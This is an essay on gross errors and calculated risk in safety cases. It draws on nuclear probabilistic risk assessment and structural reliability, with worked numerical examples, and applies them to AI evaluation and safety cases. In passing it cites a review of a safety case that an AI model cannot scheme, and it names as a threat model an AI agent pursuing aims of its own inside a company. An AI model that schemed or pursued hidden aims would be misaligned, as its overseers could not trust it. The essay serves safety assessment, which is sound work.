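# Gross errors and calculated risk in safety cases, from structural engineering to AI evaluation

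## Safety cases, calculated risks and gross errors

In safety engineering, a gross error is a mistake in concept, data, calculation or execution that lies outside the variation a safety analysis allows for and makes its result invalid. Engineers distinguish it from calculated risk, which is the probability of harm that an analysis gives if its model and data are adequate. A dam may burst in a flood that its designers foresaw, expected once in ten thousand years and accepted as a risk. It may also burst because they misread the rock beneath it, in which case their estimate did not apply to the dam they built. Structural engineers were already writing about gross errors in the 1970s. People who assess advanced AI systems now face a similar problem, because they too have to work out the figures and decide how far to trust the analysis behind them.

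### Claims, argument and evidence

Such an analysis usually appears in a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines the term for AI in nearly the same words and adds that some AI developers' safety frameworks refer to safety cases.

A safety case consists of claims, evidence such as test results or operating records, and the argument that connects them. The top-level claim is the statement about safety that the case is meant to establish. In an example from *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025), the top-level claim is that deploying an AI system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Two subclaims support it, namely that in any realistic setting the system would not help attackers who use conventional cyberattacks,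 even with its safeguards removed, and that it poses no risk of novel cyberattacks. Each subclaim needs support in turn, until the argument reaches claims that rest directly on evidence.

Bloomfield and Rushby were among the first to propose structured safety cases. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2024), they want each step to be deductive, so that the subclaims together entail the claim above them. In the cyber example, this requires a further claim that conventional and novel attacks cover every way the system could raise cyber risk. They call such a condition a side-claim. A side-claim is easy to leave unstated, and if it is false, the conclusion can be wrong even when the evidence for the subclaims is excellent.

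The safety case comes at the end of a longer process. Engineers describe the environment, decide what the system should do, search for hazards, write safety requirements, and check that the requirements deal with all the hazards. They then specify and build the system and verify that it meets the requirements. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, no accident of a modern aircraft has come from a failure of that final verification, and all of them trace to the safety requirements or the work behind them. If this sweeping claim is even roughly right, engineers in a mature industry rarely fail to build what they specified, and the weak point is the description of the problem.

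### How a calculation arrives at a figure

In the nuclear industry, much of the evidence is numerical and comes from probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), a family of methods for estimating how often a complex system will fail. Analysts draw two kinds of diagram, event trees and fault trees. An event tree starts from an initiating event, such as a power cut at the plant, and traces what might happen next. A fault tree starts from a failure and works backward to the combinations of smaller failures that could produce it. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes the event tree as inductive and the fault tree as deductive.

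The branches end in basic events, such as a valve that sticks or an operator who misses an alarm. Analysts give each event a frequency or a probability, based on records where they have them. Probabilities multiply when several independent failures must all happen, and very nearly add when any one of several rare failures is enough.

Suppose a plant has two backup pumps, either of which can cool it alone. Each pump fails to start 1 time in 1,000. Cooling fails only if both pumps fail, so if the failures are independent, the calculated risk is 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or 1 in a million, each time the plant needs the pumps.

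Suppose each pump's true failure rate is three times the rate estimated from the records. The true probability is then 3/1,000 × 3/1,000, or 9 in a million. The threefold error in the rate becomes a ninefold error in the result because the rate enters the product twice. The analysts could have allowed for this by giving the pump rate a range, from a third of their estimate to three times it. The range for the result would then have reached 9 in a million.

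Now suppose the pump rates are exactly right, but both pumps stand in one basement and the analysts never considered that a flood would disable them together. The chance that the basement is flooded when the plant needs the pumps is 1 in 10,000, or 100 in a million. Adding the original 1 in a million gives a true figure of about 101 in a million, roughly 100 times the calculated one. Error bars on the pump rates would not have revealed this, because the flood is not in the tree.

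The omission also misdirects effort. If the owner installs a third pump in the same basement, the calculated risk falls a thousandfold, to 1 in a billion, but the true risk falls by only about 1 percent.

### Parameter, model and completeness uncertainty

The standard vocabulary for these doubts comes from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Its *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (NUREG-1855; Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017) begins by separating aleatory from epistemic uncertainty. Aleatory uncertainty is the randomness of the events themselves. Nobody can know whether a pump will start today, and the figure of 1 in a million expresses that randomness. Epistemic uncertainty is lack of knowledge about whether the model and its numbers describe the real plant, and the document divides it into three types.

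**Parameter uncertainty** is doubt about the value of an input, such as whether a pump fails 1 or 3 times in 1,000. It arises because serious failures are rare, which makes data scarce, and because maintenance logs do not always show whether a fault would have stopped the component from working. Analysts usually give each input a probability distribution and carry the distributions through the calculation.

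Squaring the average failure rate can still underestimate the chance that both pumps fail. Suppose the analysts think the rate is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5 in 1,000. The average is 1 in 1,000, and its square is 1 in a million, as before. But both pumps' rates come from the same records, so if one is high, the other is too. The analysts should therefore square each possible rate first and then average the results, which gives (0.25 + 2.25)/2, or 1.25 in a million. Drouin and colleagues call this dependence the state-of-knowledge correlation, and most current PRA software can account for it.

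**Model uncertainty** is doubt about the form of the model, where analysts could defend several approaches and none is clearly more correct. NUREG-1855 gives the example of uncertainty over whether a scenario requires one pump or two. If the plant above needs both pumps for cooling, the failure of either one is enough, and the probability of losing cooling is just under 2 in 1,000, about two thousand times the original figure. Treating the pump failures as independent is also a modelling choice. If the second pump fails one time in ten when the first has failed, say because the same technician serviced both, the probability that both fail is 1/1,000 × 1/10, or 1 in 10,000.

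Analysts commonly choose one approach and then test whether a credible alternative would change the decision. They may also adopt what NUREG-1855 calls a consensus model, one with a published basis that experts have reviewed and widely adopted. Drouin and colleagues write that this essentially removes the need to address the uncertainty. That is true of the paperwork for a licensing decision, but the consensus model may still not fit the plant.

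**Completeness uncertainty** is doubt about what the analysis has left out. Some omissions are deliberate. A plant may have no earthquake analysis, or its analysts may have skipped fires that follow earthquakes because they expected those fires to add little risk. Analysts can address these known gaps by extending the model or by showing that a pessimistic upper bound on the missing risk is small. For omissions that nobody has noticed, the NRC relies on safety margins, along with monitoring and corrective action once the plant is running. In its study of PRA, the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, also warned that analysts may not have identified every event that could start an accident. It listed floods among the external causes of accidents that analysts understood incompletely.

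The types overlap. Drouin and colleagues concede that changing a parameter can amount to subtly changing the form of the model. They classify omitted initiating events as model uncertainty in their introduction and as completeness uncertainty in their definitions. The flood could also be classified as either a missing event or a false assumption that the pumps fail independently. In practice, the more important difference is how well analysts can handle each type. Methods for parameter uncertainty are fairly mature, while the other two are usually treated less formally. An error bar on a published risk figure is therefore likely to reflect doubt about the inputs far better than doubt about the tree.

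### What makes an error gross

A gross error is an actual fault in the analysts' work, whether or not they had any doubts, whereas uncertainty is a state of their knowledge. Omitting the flood was a gross error because the analysis allowed for random pump failures at rates near 1 in 1,000, and a flood that disables both pumps at once lies outside that variation. The omission made the result wrong by a factor of 100. *Causes of structural failures with steel structures* (2017) makes a similar distinction between gross human error and the "normal" variations in parameters that ordinary design takes into account.

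A gross error can also be a wrong parameter value. If the records put the pump failure rate at 1 in 100 and an analyst types 1 in 1,000, the true probability of losing both pumps is 100 in a million, not the calculated 1 in a million. This error is almost exactly as large as the one caused by omitting the flood. Some omissions, however, don't invalidate the calculation. Including a meteorite strike with a probability of 1 in a billion would change the pump figure by only a tenth of a percent.

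*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), an AI auditing proposal, uses a narrower term, "abstraction error", for mistakes that arise in one common way. An abstraction error is a wrong conclusion that comes from treating an analysis of part of a system, such as one component in isolation, as enough to judge the whole. Assessing the two pumps without considering their basement would be an example.

A gross error is a fault relative to a particular analysis, not a class of event, so it can become a calculated risk when the analysis changes. Once an inspector notices the old water mark on the basement wall, the analysts can add a branch for the flood and give it a probability of 1 in 10,000. The tree's total becomes 101 in a million, and the flood is now a calculated risk, even though the river hasn't changed. By the same reasoning, analysts who state plainly that they did not consider floods have made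 no gross error, but a manager who then treats their figure as the plant's whole risk has made one.

Engineers have tried to include the errors themselves in the model. Nowak (1979), in *Effect of Human Error on Structural Safety*, extended the probabilistic model of a structure to allow for the higher risk of failure from possible errors. *Models for Human Error in Structural Reliability* gives a more detailed treatment, with a binomial distribution for errors in separate tasks, a Poisson process for errors during continuous production, and a sequence of pass-or-fail trials for checking. The purpose is to decide how to allocate checking effort. Engineers can estimate how often designers make errors without knowing what the next error will be.

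*Fundamental Postulate in Structural Safety* (1983) argues against merging the two and proposes that engineers express safety as a pair of numbers: the theoretical failure probability, which disregards gross errors, and some measure of proneness to failure from gross errors. The designer would treat them as independent variables. For the two-pump plant, the pair is more informative than a blend because a third pump greatly improves the theoretical probability but does not change the chance that the designers have overlooked something. The second number is hard to estimate. A rate of past mistakes helps somewhat, but only if the new design resembles the old ones. Engineers still need the second number. *System Reliability*, a text on structural reliability methods, warns that these methods yield failure probabilities much smaller than the ones engineers observe, and attributes the difference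 to gross errors.

### How safe the system is, and how confident one may be

Bloomfield and Rushby similarly hold that a finished safety case should deliver two judgments, about how safe the system is and how confident its assessors can be in that assessment. Risk belongs to the first judgment. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) defines risk as the severity of a harm multiplied by its frequency, so for a harm of fixed severity, a bound on the frequency limits the risk. For example, the first judgment might be that the probability of a critical failure is below one in a billion per hour, and the second that the assessors are 95 percent confident in that bound, and so expect to be wrong one time in twenty.

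Barrett and colleagues illustrate the difference with a weather forecaster who predicts sun for tomorrow. In the past, the sun has shone on 95 percent of the days for which she predicted it. That 95 percent describes how reliable her forecasts are, and it would apply equally if her forecast were itself a probability. For the pumps, the forecast is the 1 in a million figure. Better data on pump failures would make that forecast more precise but would barely affect the doubt about whether anyone had looked at the basement. Combining the forecast and the doubt into a single probability also requires an estimate of the risk if the analysis is wrong.

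A developer can to some extent trade one judgment against the other. Barrett and colleagues compare a very strong claim, that a system poses no cyber risk at all, with the weaker claim that the probability of harm above a stated size is no more than a stated percentage. The weaker claim allows for more risk, but the argument for it may deserve more confidence.

A design change can also raise safety more than it raises confidence. If engineers add a backup component of a different make, Bloomfield and Rushby expect safety to rise, probably by a lot. Confidence rises less, because nobody can assume that the two components fail independently and it is very hard to work out how much the backup helps. An argument from physics can give more confidence. For example, a civil reactor cannot explode like a bomb because its core does not contain enough fissile material. This argument leaves fewer places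 where an analyst could miss a branch than a calculation that an explosion is very unlikely, and Bloomfield and Rushby consider it much stronger.

High confidence in a safety case requires even higher confidence in each of its parts when all of them must hold. Barrett and colleagues examined a fragment of a cyber safety case with only seven such parts, far fewer than a full case has, and found that 95 percent confidence in the whole required 99.3 percent confidence in each (0.993 multiplied by itself seven times is about 0.952). They doubt that assessors could be this confident in judgments about uncertain future events, though they note that several independent arguments for the same claim might make the requirement less strict. Any such percentage also comes largely from expert judgment, and the experts may be the same people who failed to consider the flood. This is one reason safety-case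 methods give so much weight to defeaters, which are specific doubts that, if true, would break a step of the argument.

### The terms as they apply to AI

The nearest AI counterpart of a pump trial is an evaluation, a process or test that measures how an AI model performs on a particular task. For example, an evaluation might show that a model solved 3 out of 20 hacking exercises. How informative that result is depends on the conceptual model behind the evaluation. A conceptual model describes the system, its surroundings and the ways it can fail, and the calculations or tests are based on that description. The fault tree with two pumps and no basement was a conceptual model. For an AI system, even what counts as the system can be unclear. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) points out that "the AI model" might mean the language model alone,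 or the model together with its tools, long-term memory and guardrails.

A threat model describes who or what could cause harm, by what means and by what route. Examples include a criminal with little training asking a chatbot for help breaking into a bank, and an AI agent inside a company pursuing aims of its own. These two threat models call for different tests, and a reassuring result under one is little evidence of safety under the other.

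Engineers also have to decide how severe a threat to prepare for. The design basis is the set of worst events or attacks that a system is designed to withstand, such as the largest credible tsunami or the heaviest object that might hit a reactor building. In security work the equivalent is a design basis threat. Engineers then don't have to analyze every possible event, since a plant that survives the worst credible tsunami should survive the smaller ones. But they do have to judge which events are credible. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge how uncertain that judgment is, and suspect that for AI it may be difficult to list a set of events with adequate coverage. Threats outside the design basis include those the designers knew about and dismissed, as well as those that never occurred to them.

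Many AI safety cases so far are inability arguments, which hold that a system is safe because it lacks the capabilities needed to cause the harm. Barrett and colleagues contrast these with control arguments, in which the system could cause harm but its operators prevent it, and trustworthiness arguments, in which the system could cause harm but there are grounds to trust that it will not. An inability argument treats a low test score as evidence of safety, so it depends heavily on what the test measures.

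Construct validity, a term from psychological testing, is the degree to which a test measures the property it is said to measure. Bloomfield and Rushby address the same issue by distinguishing the measured claim from the useful claim. For example, the measured claim might be that a model failed 17 of 20 hacking exercises, and the useful claim that it could not help anyone break into a real company. Getting from the first to the second requires a theory of how the exercises relate to real attacks, and they say that AI evaluation lacks such theories. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) cites an assessment in which substitute tasks gave only weak support to the stronger claims about what a model could not do. A thousand more runs of a test would shrink the error bar on the score but would not supply the missing theory, just as a thousand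 more pump trials would shrink the error bar on the failure rate but leave the basement missing from the tree.

The pump example makes AI risk analysis look easier than it is, because every engineer would draw the same tree for the two pumps, apart from the flood. For catastrophic AI risks, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* observes that experts dispute the structure of the scenarios as well as the values of the key parameters, and that existing work mostly conveys this uncertainty through narrative or a range of scenarios, without explicit probabilities. When experts disagree about the structure of the tree, a narrow error bar on any one input provides little reassurance.

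## Gross errors in structural engineering

Structural engineers largely agree on how to calculate the chance that a beam will break, so their field shows how far a well-founded calculation can differ from experience. In the 1970s and 1980s they studied why buildings had failed and found that the calculation left out most of the causes. They then disagreed about whether to include them.

### How the theory arrives at a failure probability

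Structural reliability theory treats the strength of a structure and the load on it as uncertain quantities, each with a probability distribution. Strength varies because no two batches of steel are identical. The load varies because nobody knows how heavy the worst snowfall of the next fifty years will be. The structure fails if the load exceeds the strength. To find how likely that is, analysts take each possible load, multiply its probability by the probability that the strength is lower, and add up the results:

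P(failure) = ∫ F_R(x) f_S(x) dx

Here f_S(x) is the probability density of the load S, and F_R(x) is the probability that the strength R is no greater than x.

When strength and load are independent and both follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), the probability of failure depends only on the reliability index β, which is the gap between mean strength and mean load divided by the standard deviation of the difference. Thoft-Christensen (2001), in *Risk Analysis in Civil Engineering*, works through a steel structure whose strength has a mean of 380 newtons per square millimetre and a standard deviation of 25. The load has a mean of 230 and a standard deviation of 43. The gap is 150 and the combined standard deviation is √(25² + 43²), or about 49.7, so β is 3.02 and the failure probability is 0.0013, or about 1 in 770.

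Designers rarely do this calculation themselves. They follow a building code, which requires them to multiply the loads and divide the strengths by partial safety factors. The committee that writes the code can choose those factors so that typical designs meet a target failure probability. The Nordic Committee on Building Regulations recommended annual targets from 1 in 1,000, for a gradual failure with minor consequences, to 1 in 10 million, for a sudden failure with very serious ones.

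These targets are hard to compare with experience. Thoft-Christensen warns that they are notional values, not frequencies that anyone should expect to observe. He reports that structural failures in Britain killed an average of 14 people a year in the early 1970s, about half of them during construction. For someone who spends most of life indoors, the risk of death was about 1 in 10 million a year. That number matches the strictest Nordic target, but it measures deaths per person, whereas the target is for failures per structure. A true failure rate would have to include collapses that hurt nobody, which owners in many countries don't have to report. *System Reliability* warns that observed failure probabilities far exceed calculated ones, but this missing data makes it hard to derive a reliable ratio. The causes of known failures are better documented than the failure rate.

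### What investigators found

*Design and Construction Error Effects on Structural Reliability* (Ellingwood, 1987) attributes most structural failures, and most of the cost of the damage, to errors in planning, design, construction and use, and the minority to random variation in loads and materials. *Human and organizational factors influencing structural safety* (Ren, Terwel and van Gelder, 2023) reviews the later literature and reports that many studies attribute 60 to 90 percent of failures to human error. Matousek and Schneider's Swiss survey of 800 cases (1976) and Alpsten's work on more than 400 steel structure failures (2017) also point to human error as the main cause.

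Thoft-Christensen reports that, in a smaller survey of the errors behind 120 building failures, over 60 percent of the failures involved inexperienced people doing the work. In about half, the major cause was a poor grasp of the relevant design concepts. For example, some designers did not know that a slender beam can twist and buckle sideways unless something braces its compressed edge. The two groups overlap because one failure can have several causes.

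These surveys cover only failures, so they can't show how likely a building with a serious error is to collapse. Even if 80 percent of collapsed buildings contained such an error, nobody has counted the flawed buildings that are still standing. The surveys do show the most engineers could gain from better control of ordinary variation. If errors cause 80 percent of failures, perfectly uniform steel and perfectly known loads would prevent at most the other 20 percent.

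"Human error" is also a broad label. Ren and colleagues complain that investigators in the construction industry usually stop once they have found a design or construction error. They seldom ask why the decision made sense to the person who took it, or whether, for example, the project budgeted too little for checking. Engineers can therefore learn little about what to change from a high percentage for human error.

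### Kinds of gross error

Thoft-Christensen sorts gross errors by the stage at which they arise:

| Stage | Kind of error | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Design concept | Unrecognised way of failing; wrong assumption about use | Designer neglects sideways buckling; tenants store heavy equipment in an office |
| Design and analysis | Missing load; misread ground data; faulty computation; confused units; error in detailing | Designer overlooks groundwater pressure; survey misses soft ground; program contains an error; kilograms read as newtons; 20 mm bars in place of 40 mm |
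| Construction | Misread drawing; wrong material; incorrect fabrication or assembly | Slab 100 mm thick in place of 150 mm; lower grade of steel; no heat treatment; misplaced reinforcement |
| Inspection | Gross defect missed | Crack in a weld |
| Use | Accidental load; change of use without a new assessment; neglected maintenance | Explosion; house turned into a public library; corrosion protection stops working |

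Thoft-Christensen also separates failures by whether anyone had designed against them. In a type A failure, the structure breaks in a way its designers had considered, but it was weaker or more heavily loaded than they thought. Most of the examples in the table could lead to failures of this type. In a type B failure, the structure breaks in a way they had not designed for.

Some type B failures happen because one engineer did not know or forgot something that colleagues knew. Training and checking can prevent these, at a cost. Others happen because the whole profession did not yet understand a problem, as was once the case with metal fatigue and the deterioration of high-alumina cement concrete. Checking designs against what was known at the time would not have found those errors. Thoft-Christensen expects occasional failures of this kind to continue.

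Not every gross error is dangerous. For example, a designer who mistakenly overestimates a load produces a structure that is stronger than necessary. Surveys of structural failures seldom include such errors because they don't cause failures.

### Errors inside the calculation

One response to the surveys was to extend the probability model. If an error is either present or absent, the total failure probability is

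P(failure) = P(failure | error) P(error) + P(failure | no error) P(no error)

where the vertical bar means "given". Thoft-Christensen's steel structure supplies two of the numbers. Suppose the builders use a lower grade of steel by mistake, so that the mean strength is 280 instead of 380. The reliability index falls from 3.02 to 1.00, and the failure probability rises from 0.0013 to 0.16, or about 1 in 6.

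He does not say how often builders make this mistake. If they make it on 1 structure in 100, the total failure probability is 0.16 × 0.01 + 0.0013 × 0.99, or about 0.0029. The error more than doubles the failure probability and accounts for about 55 percent of the failures. Errors can therefore cause most of the failures in a survey even when most engineers and builders work carefully.

A single substitution of steel is easy to model because it changes only one distribution. Early on, Rackwitz represented errors in general as extra random effects added to the existing model. As Ren and colleagues recount, Bosshard objected that errors also affect the model of how the structure behaves. Nowak allowed for this by distinguishing four changes an error might require: a different distribution for an existing quantity, a new quantity, a different condition for failure, or an entirely new way of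 failing. The forgotten buckling mode requires the last of these. Lind later added combinations, since a real structure may contain several errors at once.

Analysts need to know each error's probability and its effect on the structure. This is difficult for building codes, because a code applies to thousands of structures by firms of very different quality, and its writers cannot know what each firm will forget. Ellingwood supported including errors in the analysis, but he set out to show why they are so hard to treat in a code.

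### One number or two

Other engineers doubted that the answer should be a single probability. In 1980 Ditlevsen argued for distinguishing formal from real structural safety, and he and Blockley published replies to each other over the next year. Ditlevsen's pair of numbers in *Fundamental Postulate in Structural Safety* (1983) was a reaction to proposals, associated with Blockley and Brown, to merge judgments about error into the result of the reliability calculation, for example with fuzzy sets.

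Fuzzy set theory allows a building site to belong to the set of badly supervised sites to a degree, such as 0.7, whereas in ordinary set theory it either belongs or does not. This suits evidence that has no frequency attached, such as an inspector's view that the contractor seems disorganised. Ren and colleagues describe how Blockley reduced the conditions of past failures to a list of parameters. Assessors judged how critical each one was and how much confidence they had in it, and he combined their answers to predict failure. Later researchers built fault trees that used calculated probabilities for physical components and fuzzy values from expert judgment for human mistakes.

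The method uses what experienced people notice, most of which a reliability calculation leaves out. The merger is a problem because a membership of 0.7 is not a frequency, and it can't be converted into a failure rate unless someone has compared past ratings with past failures. Without that comparison, nobody can tell whether the merged figure is too high or too low. Fuzzy ratings are easier to justify as a way of deciding which projects deserve a closer look.

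Ditlevsen's pair keeps the two figures separate, which can matter when deciding how to make a building safer. Suppose one building has a theoretical failure probability of 1 in 10,000 and almost no chance of a gross error. A second has a theoretical failure probability of 1 in a million, but a 1 in 100 chance of containing a gross error, which would cause failure 1 time in 100. The total failure probability of each is about 1 in 10,000. The first building needs more steel and the second needs someone else to check it for errors, but the owner could not tell this from the totals alone.

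However, an owner choosing between designs has to weigh the two numbers against each other if one design has the better theoretical probability and the other is less prone to error. *Structural Reliability Methods*, which Ditlevsen himself later wrote with Madsen (2005), combines the two numbers using the same sum as the error-inclusive model, with a separate term for each possible "radical error". A radical error is a rare and drastic mismatch between the structure and the theoretical model.

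They also qualify the idea that the two numbers vary independently. They argue that proneness to error depends mainly on a structure's layout and only slightly on the dimensions of its parts, so a designer can usually treat the probability of error as fixed while choosing how thick to make a column. One exception is a very stout column. It looks like a pillar, so its designer may forget to check whether it could buckle, whereas a slender column is an obvious reminder to check. In that case, a lower theoretical failure probability goes with a higher probability of error.

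Analysts can provide both the sum and the pair by publishing the terms of the sum separately. The owner of the second building would then see a theoretical contribution of 1 in a million beside an error contribution of 1 in 10,000. This seems the most useful of the proposals because it shows where further spending would do the most good and still allows designs to be compared. The error term still does not account for failure modes that the profession has yet to discover.

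### Why larger safety factors stop some errors and not others

A simpler remedy is to build everything stronger. Suppose the designer of the steel structure adds 50 to its mean strength, whichever grade of steel arrives. The theoretical failure probability falls from 0.0013 to about 0.00003. With the wrong steel, it falls from 0.16 to about 0.022. If the mistake still happens 1 time in 100, the total failure probability falls from 0.0029 to 0.00025, an elevenfold improvement. The extra strength protects against both the error and ordinary variation, although the error now accounts for nearly 90 percent of the remaining failures.

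Now suppose the error is an overlooked mode of failure that has nothing to do with the strength of the steel, such as erosion of the soil under the foundations. Suppose it also has a probability of 1 in 100 and causes failure 16 percent of the time. The same extra strength then reduces the total only from 0.0029 to a little over 0.0016, and further strength cannot bring it below 0.0016.

Ditlevsen and Madsen's equations express this difference in terms of cost. Let p be the theoretical failure probability, c(p) the cost of building to that standard, and d the loss if the structure fails. If errors are impossible, the cheapest design overall is the one for which −c′(p) = d, meaning that the cost of a little more safety equals the loss it avoids. With errors, the condition becomes

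−c′(p) = d × (1 + Σ [h_i′(p) − 1] e_i)

where e_i is the probability of error i, h_i(p) is the probability of failure given that error, and h_i′(p) is the rate at which it changes with p. Ditlevsen and Madsen say that without modelling the consequences of the errors, it is difficult to see whether the sum can be neglected.

For the steel structure, h′ is about 57 at the original design if added strength raises the mean equally for both grades. With an error probability of 0.01, the bracket is 1.56, so extra strength is worth 56 percent more than the error-free theory implies. For the eroded foundation, h′ is zero and the bracket is 0.99, so the best design hardly changes.

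Safety factors can cover errors that weaken a structure in a foreseen way only if those errors are small enough. The lower grade of steel reduces strength by about a quarter, which a generous margin may absorb. But using 20 mm bars instead of 40 mm bars removes three quarters of the reinforcement's cross-section, and a designer who reads kilograms as newtons underestimates the load almost tenfold. No economical safety factor covers mistakes that large. Allen, whom Ren and colleagues quote, concluded that safety factors help but are "essentially ineffective against most failures due to human error".

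Some attempts to add safety have side effects. Thoft-Christensen points out that a higher safety factor may lead a designer to choose thicker reinforcing bars, which can have a lower average yield stress than the bars they replace. The real capacity may then rise less than the nominal capacity, or even fall. Longer and more refined codes also tend to increase the risk of a major mistake in using them.

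The record of failures can also mislead the committees that set safety factors. Thoft-Christensen, in *Recent Advances in Structural Systems Reliability Theory*, says that committees often relaxed the factors for a type of structure after a decade with few failures and tightened them after a bad one. If gross errors cause most failures, a decade with few of them may reflect careful checking more than surplus strength. A committee that then lowers the factors would be removing a margin with little evidence about whether it is needed.

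### How often engineers err and checkers notice

The error-inclusive formula requires a value for P(error), and from the 1980s Melchers and Stewart tried to measure the error rates of the individual tasks that contribute to it. Melchers gave 423 engineering students three elementary tasks: looking up a value in a table, doing a numerical calculation and ranking numbers. Stewart later surveyed 25 small design tasks of similar difficulty and found an average error rate of 0.0163, or about 1 in 61.

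This is not the rate of gross errors. A design with 50 such tasks, independent errors and no checking would have a 56 percent chance of containing at least one mistake. Since most buildings don't fall down, most of these mistakes must be small, harmless or corrected later. Melchers and Stewart therefore also needed to model how large the errors were and whether anyone caught them. They simulated a design as a sequence of small tasks, introduced errors at the measured rates, and compared the resulting structure with one designed without mistakes.

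The data also counted against some convenient assumptions. Melchers found that errors depended on the complexity of the task, which did not fit the Poisson process in *Models for Human Error in Structural Reliability*. Stewart found that a beta-binomial distribution, which lets the error rate vary, fitted better than a plain binomial one, which assumes a constant rate. When the rate varies, errors cluster, so an average of 1 in 61 can hide a few designs with many errors and a large number with none.

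To study checking, the researchers gave practising engineers wind-load calculations for a low-rise frame, with several errors planted in the calculations. They examined how often the engineers found an error depending on its size, its effect on the design and the time spent looking. The existing mathematical models of checking were too simple for the results. Stewart and Melchers (1989), in *Checking Models in Structural Design*, brought together surveys of engineers checking their own work, detailed independent checks and quick overviews. They proposed a different model for each, accounting for the size of the error, the time available and the checker's experience. They described their data as limited and the results as preliminary.

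Simulations with such models suggest that a few checks are enough. Ren and colleagues report that Nowak, who took the cost of checking into account, found that one or two checks were optimal. Stewart and Melchers found that one to three checks, and usually two, brought the reliability of a simulated design back to the error-free level. In a later simulation of a beam design, De Haan found that adding normal supervision to self-checking reduced the failure probability by a factor of about 2.4. For construction, however, Stewart concluded that site inspection remained insufficient to deal with builders' errors.

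These results depend on which errors the checkers can recognise. Suppose each check finds 60 percent of errors, independently of the others. Two checks leave 16 percent, which in the steel example would lower the total failure probability from 0.0029 to about 0.0016. But if half of the errors come from a misconception that the designer and both checkers share, the checks leave 58 percent of errors in place, and the total falls only to about 0.0022. A third or fourth checker with the same training would hardly lower it further. A simulation based on table look-ups and arithmetic cannot reveal this problem, because a second competent person can recognise an arithmetic slip.

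### Sixteen engineers and one building

Ordinary design work, unlike a test with planted errors, may have no known right answer, and competent engineers can reach different results without any of them noticing a mistake. Fröderberg and Thelandersson (2015) tested this in *Uncertainty caused variability in preliminary structural design of buildings* with a round robin, in which sixteen Swedish structural engineers separately assessed the same five-storey concrete building. They made a structural check, calculated the building's stability, and did a load takedown, which means adding up the weight from the roof downward to find what each column must carry.

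The conditions resembled those of a real project. According to Fröderberg's *Konceptuell design av bärande system* (2015), the participants worked individually and had one week for each task. The task was relatively well defined, yet the highest calculated load for one column was three times the lowest. Fröderberg and Thelandersson studied the spread as an effect of uncertainties in the engineers' knowledge and experience.

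A factor of three is large compared with the margins in a typical calculation. Suppose the true load was the geometric mean of the highest and lowest estimates, so that the lowest was too small by a factor of √3, or about 1.7. If the designer of Thoft-Christensen's steel structure had underestimated the load by that factor and scaled the strength to match, the mean strength would have been about 219 instead of 380. That is below the mean load of 230, and the failure probability would have been close to 60 percent. This is only an illustration, since the Swedish exercise covered preliminary design and later work on a real project might have corrected the estimate. But it shows that differences between qualified engineers' load estimates can be as serious as using the wrong steel.

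The spread also makes it hard to separate gross errors from normal variation, because some of the sixteen people may have made plain mistakes while others may have made different but defensible assumptions. Reliability analysts allow for model uncertainty by comparing the actual strength of tested components with the strength a formula predicts. That comparison measures how good the formula is when applied correctly, but not the variation that arises when sixteen people each decide which floor areas rest on which column.

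Two decades before the Swedish result, Bürge and Schneider (1994), in *Variability in Professional Design*, asked 32 experienced engineers to analyse a relatively simple, well-defined structure and dimension its reinforcement, in order to study how much the results varied. Exercises of this kind suggest checking a design by making a separate estimate from the drawings. A reviewer who instead goes through one engineer's load takedown line by line may find the arithmetic sound and accept its assumptions without noticing them. Making a separate estimate gives the reviewer a better chance of discovering that the column load could be three times as large.

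## How a possible flaw in the analysis changes the calculated risk

Even after a separate estimate, a small chance remains that everyone involved missed the same thing. That chance hardly matters if the calculated risk is 1 in 10, but it can matter more than the calculation itself if the calculated risk is one in a billion, because very few arguments are reliable enough to be wrong only once in a billion times. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) shows how to account for the chance of such a mistake.

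### From one in a billion to one in a million

Suppose a report concludes that the probability of a catastrophe is one in a billion. Strictly, this is the probability of the catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. Let X mean that the catastrophe happens and A that the argument is sound. Since the argument is either sound or unsound, the total probability is the sum over the two cases:

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

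Structural engineers used the same sum to account for mistakes in a building, whereas here it accounts for a possible mistake in the assessment. The report gives only P(X | A), so its readers have to estimate the other terms.

In Ord and colleagues' example, the argument looks very solid. The reader puts the chance of a flaw at 1 in 1,000, and the chance of a catastrophe if the argument is flawed at 1 in 1,000 too. The first term is then just under one in a billion, and the second is 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million, so the total is about a thousand times the reported figure. If the catastrophe did happen, the odds would be about 1,000 to 1 that the argument had been flawed. A proof that the catastrophe is impossible would barely lower the total, because it would only set the first term to zero.

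Doubt about a report's argument can raise or lower the calculated risk. If a report put the probability of catastrophe at 99 percent, doubt would lower the figure. But when a report gives one in a billion, doubt raises the total because nearly every other value is higher.

A more serious objection is that P(X | not A) is mostly guesswork, and Ord and colleagues agree that people have very little idea what value to give it. The guess largely determines the result. With a reported risk of one in a billion and a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw, the totals are roughly as follows:

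| Probability of catastrophe if the argument is unsound | Total probability |
|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 2 in a billion |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Certain | 1 in 1,000 |

The guessed term, P(X | not A), is the probability that a reader should assign to the catastrophe after discarding the argument and keeping all other evidence. A flaw in the proof that a bridge is safe does not weaken the bridge, and the reader can still use the record of similar bridges. Such evidence is sometimes strong, but for a new kind of experiment there may be hardly any.

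The formula is therefore more useful for working backward from an acceptable risk than for producing a new risk figure. In this example, the flaw adds no more than one in a billion to the risk only if P(X | not A) is one in a million or less. Readers can then ask whether anyone has given a reason to believe that it is.

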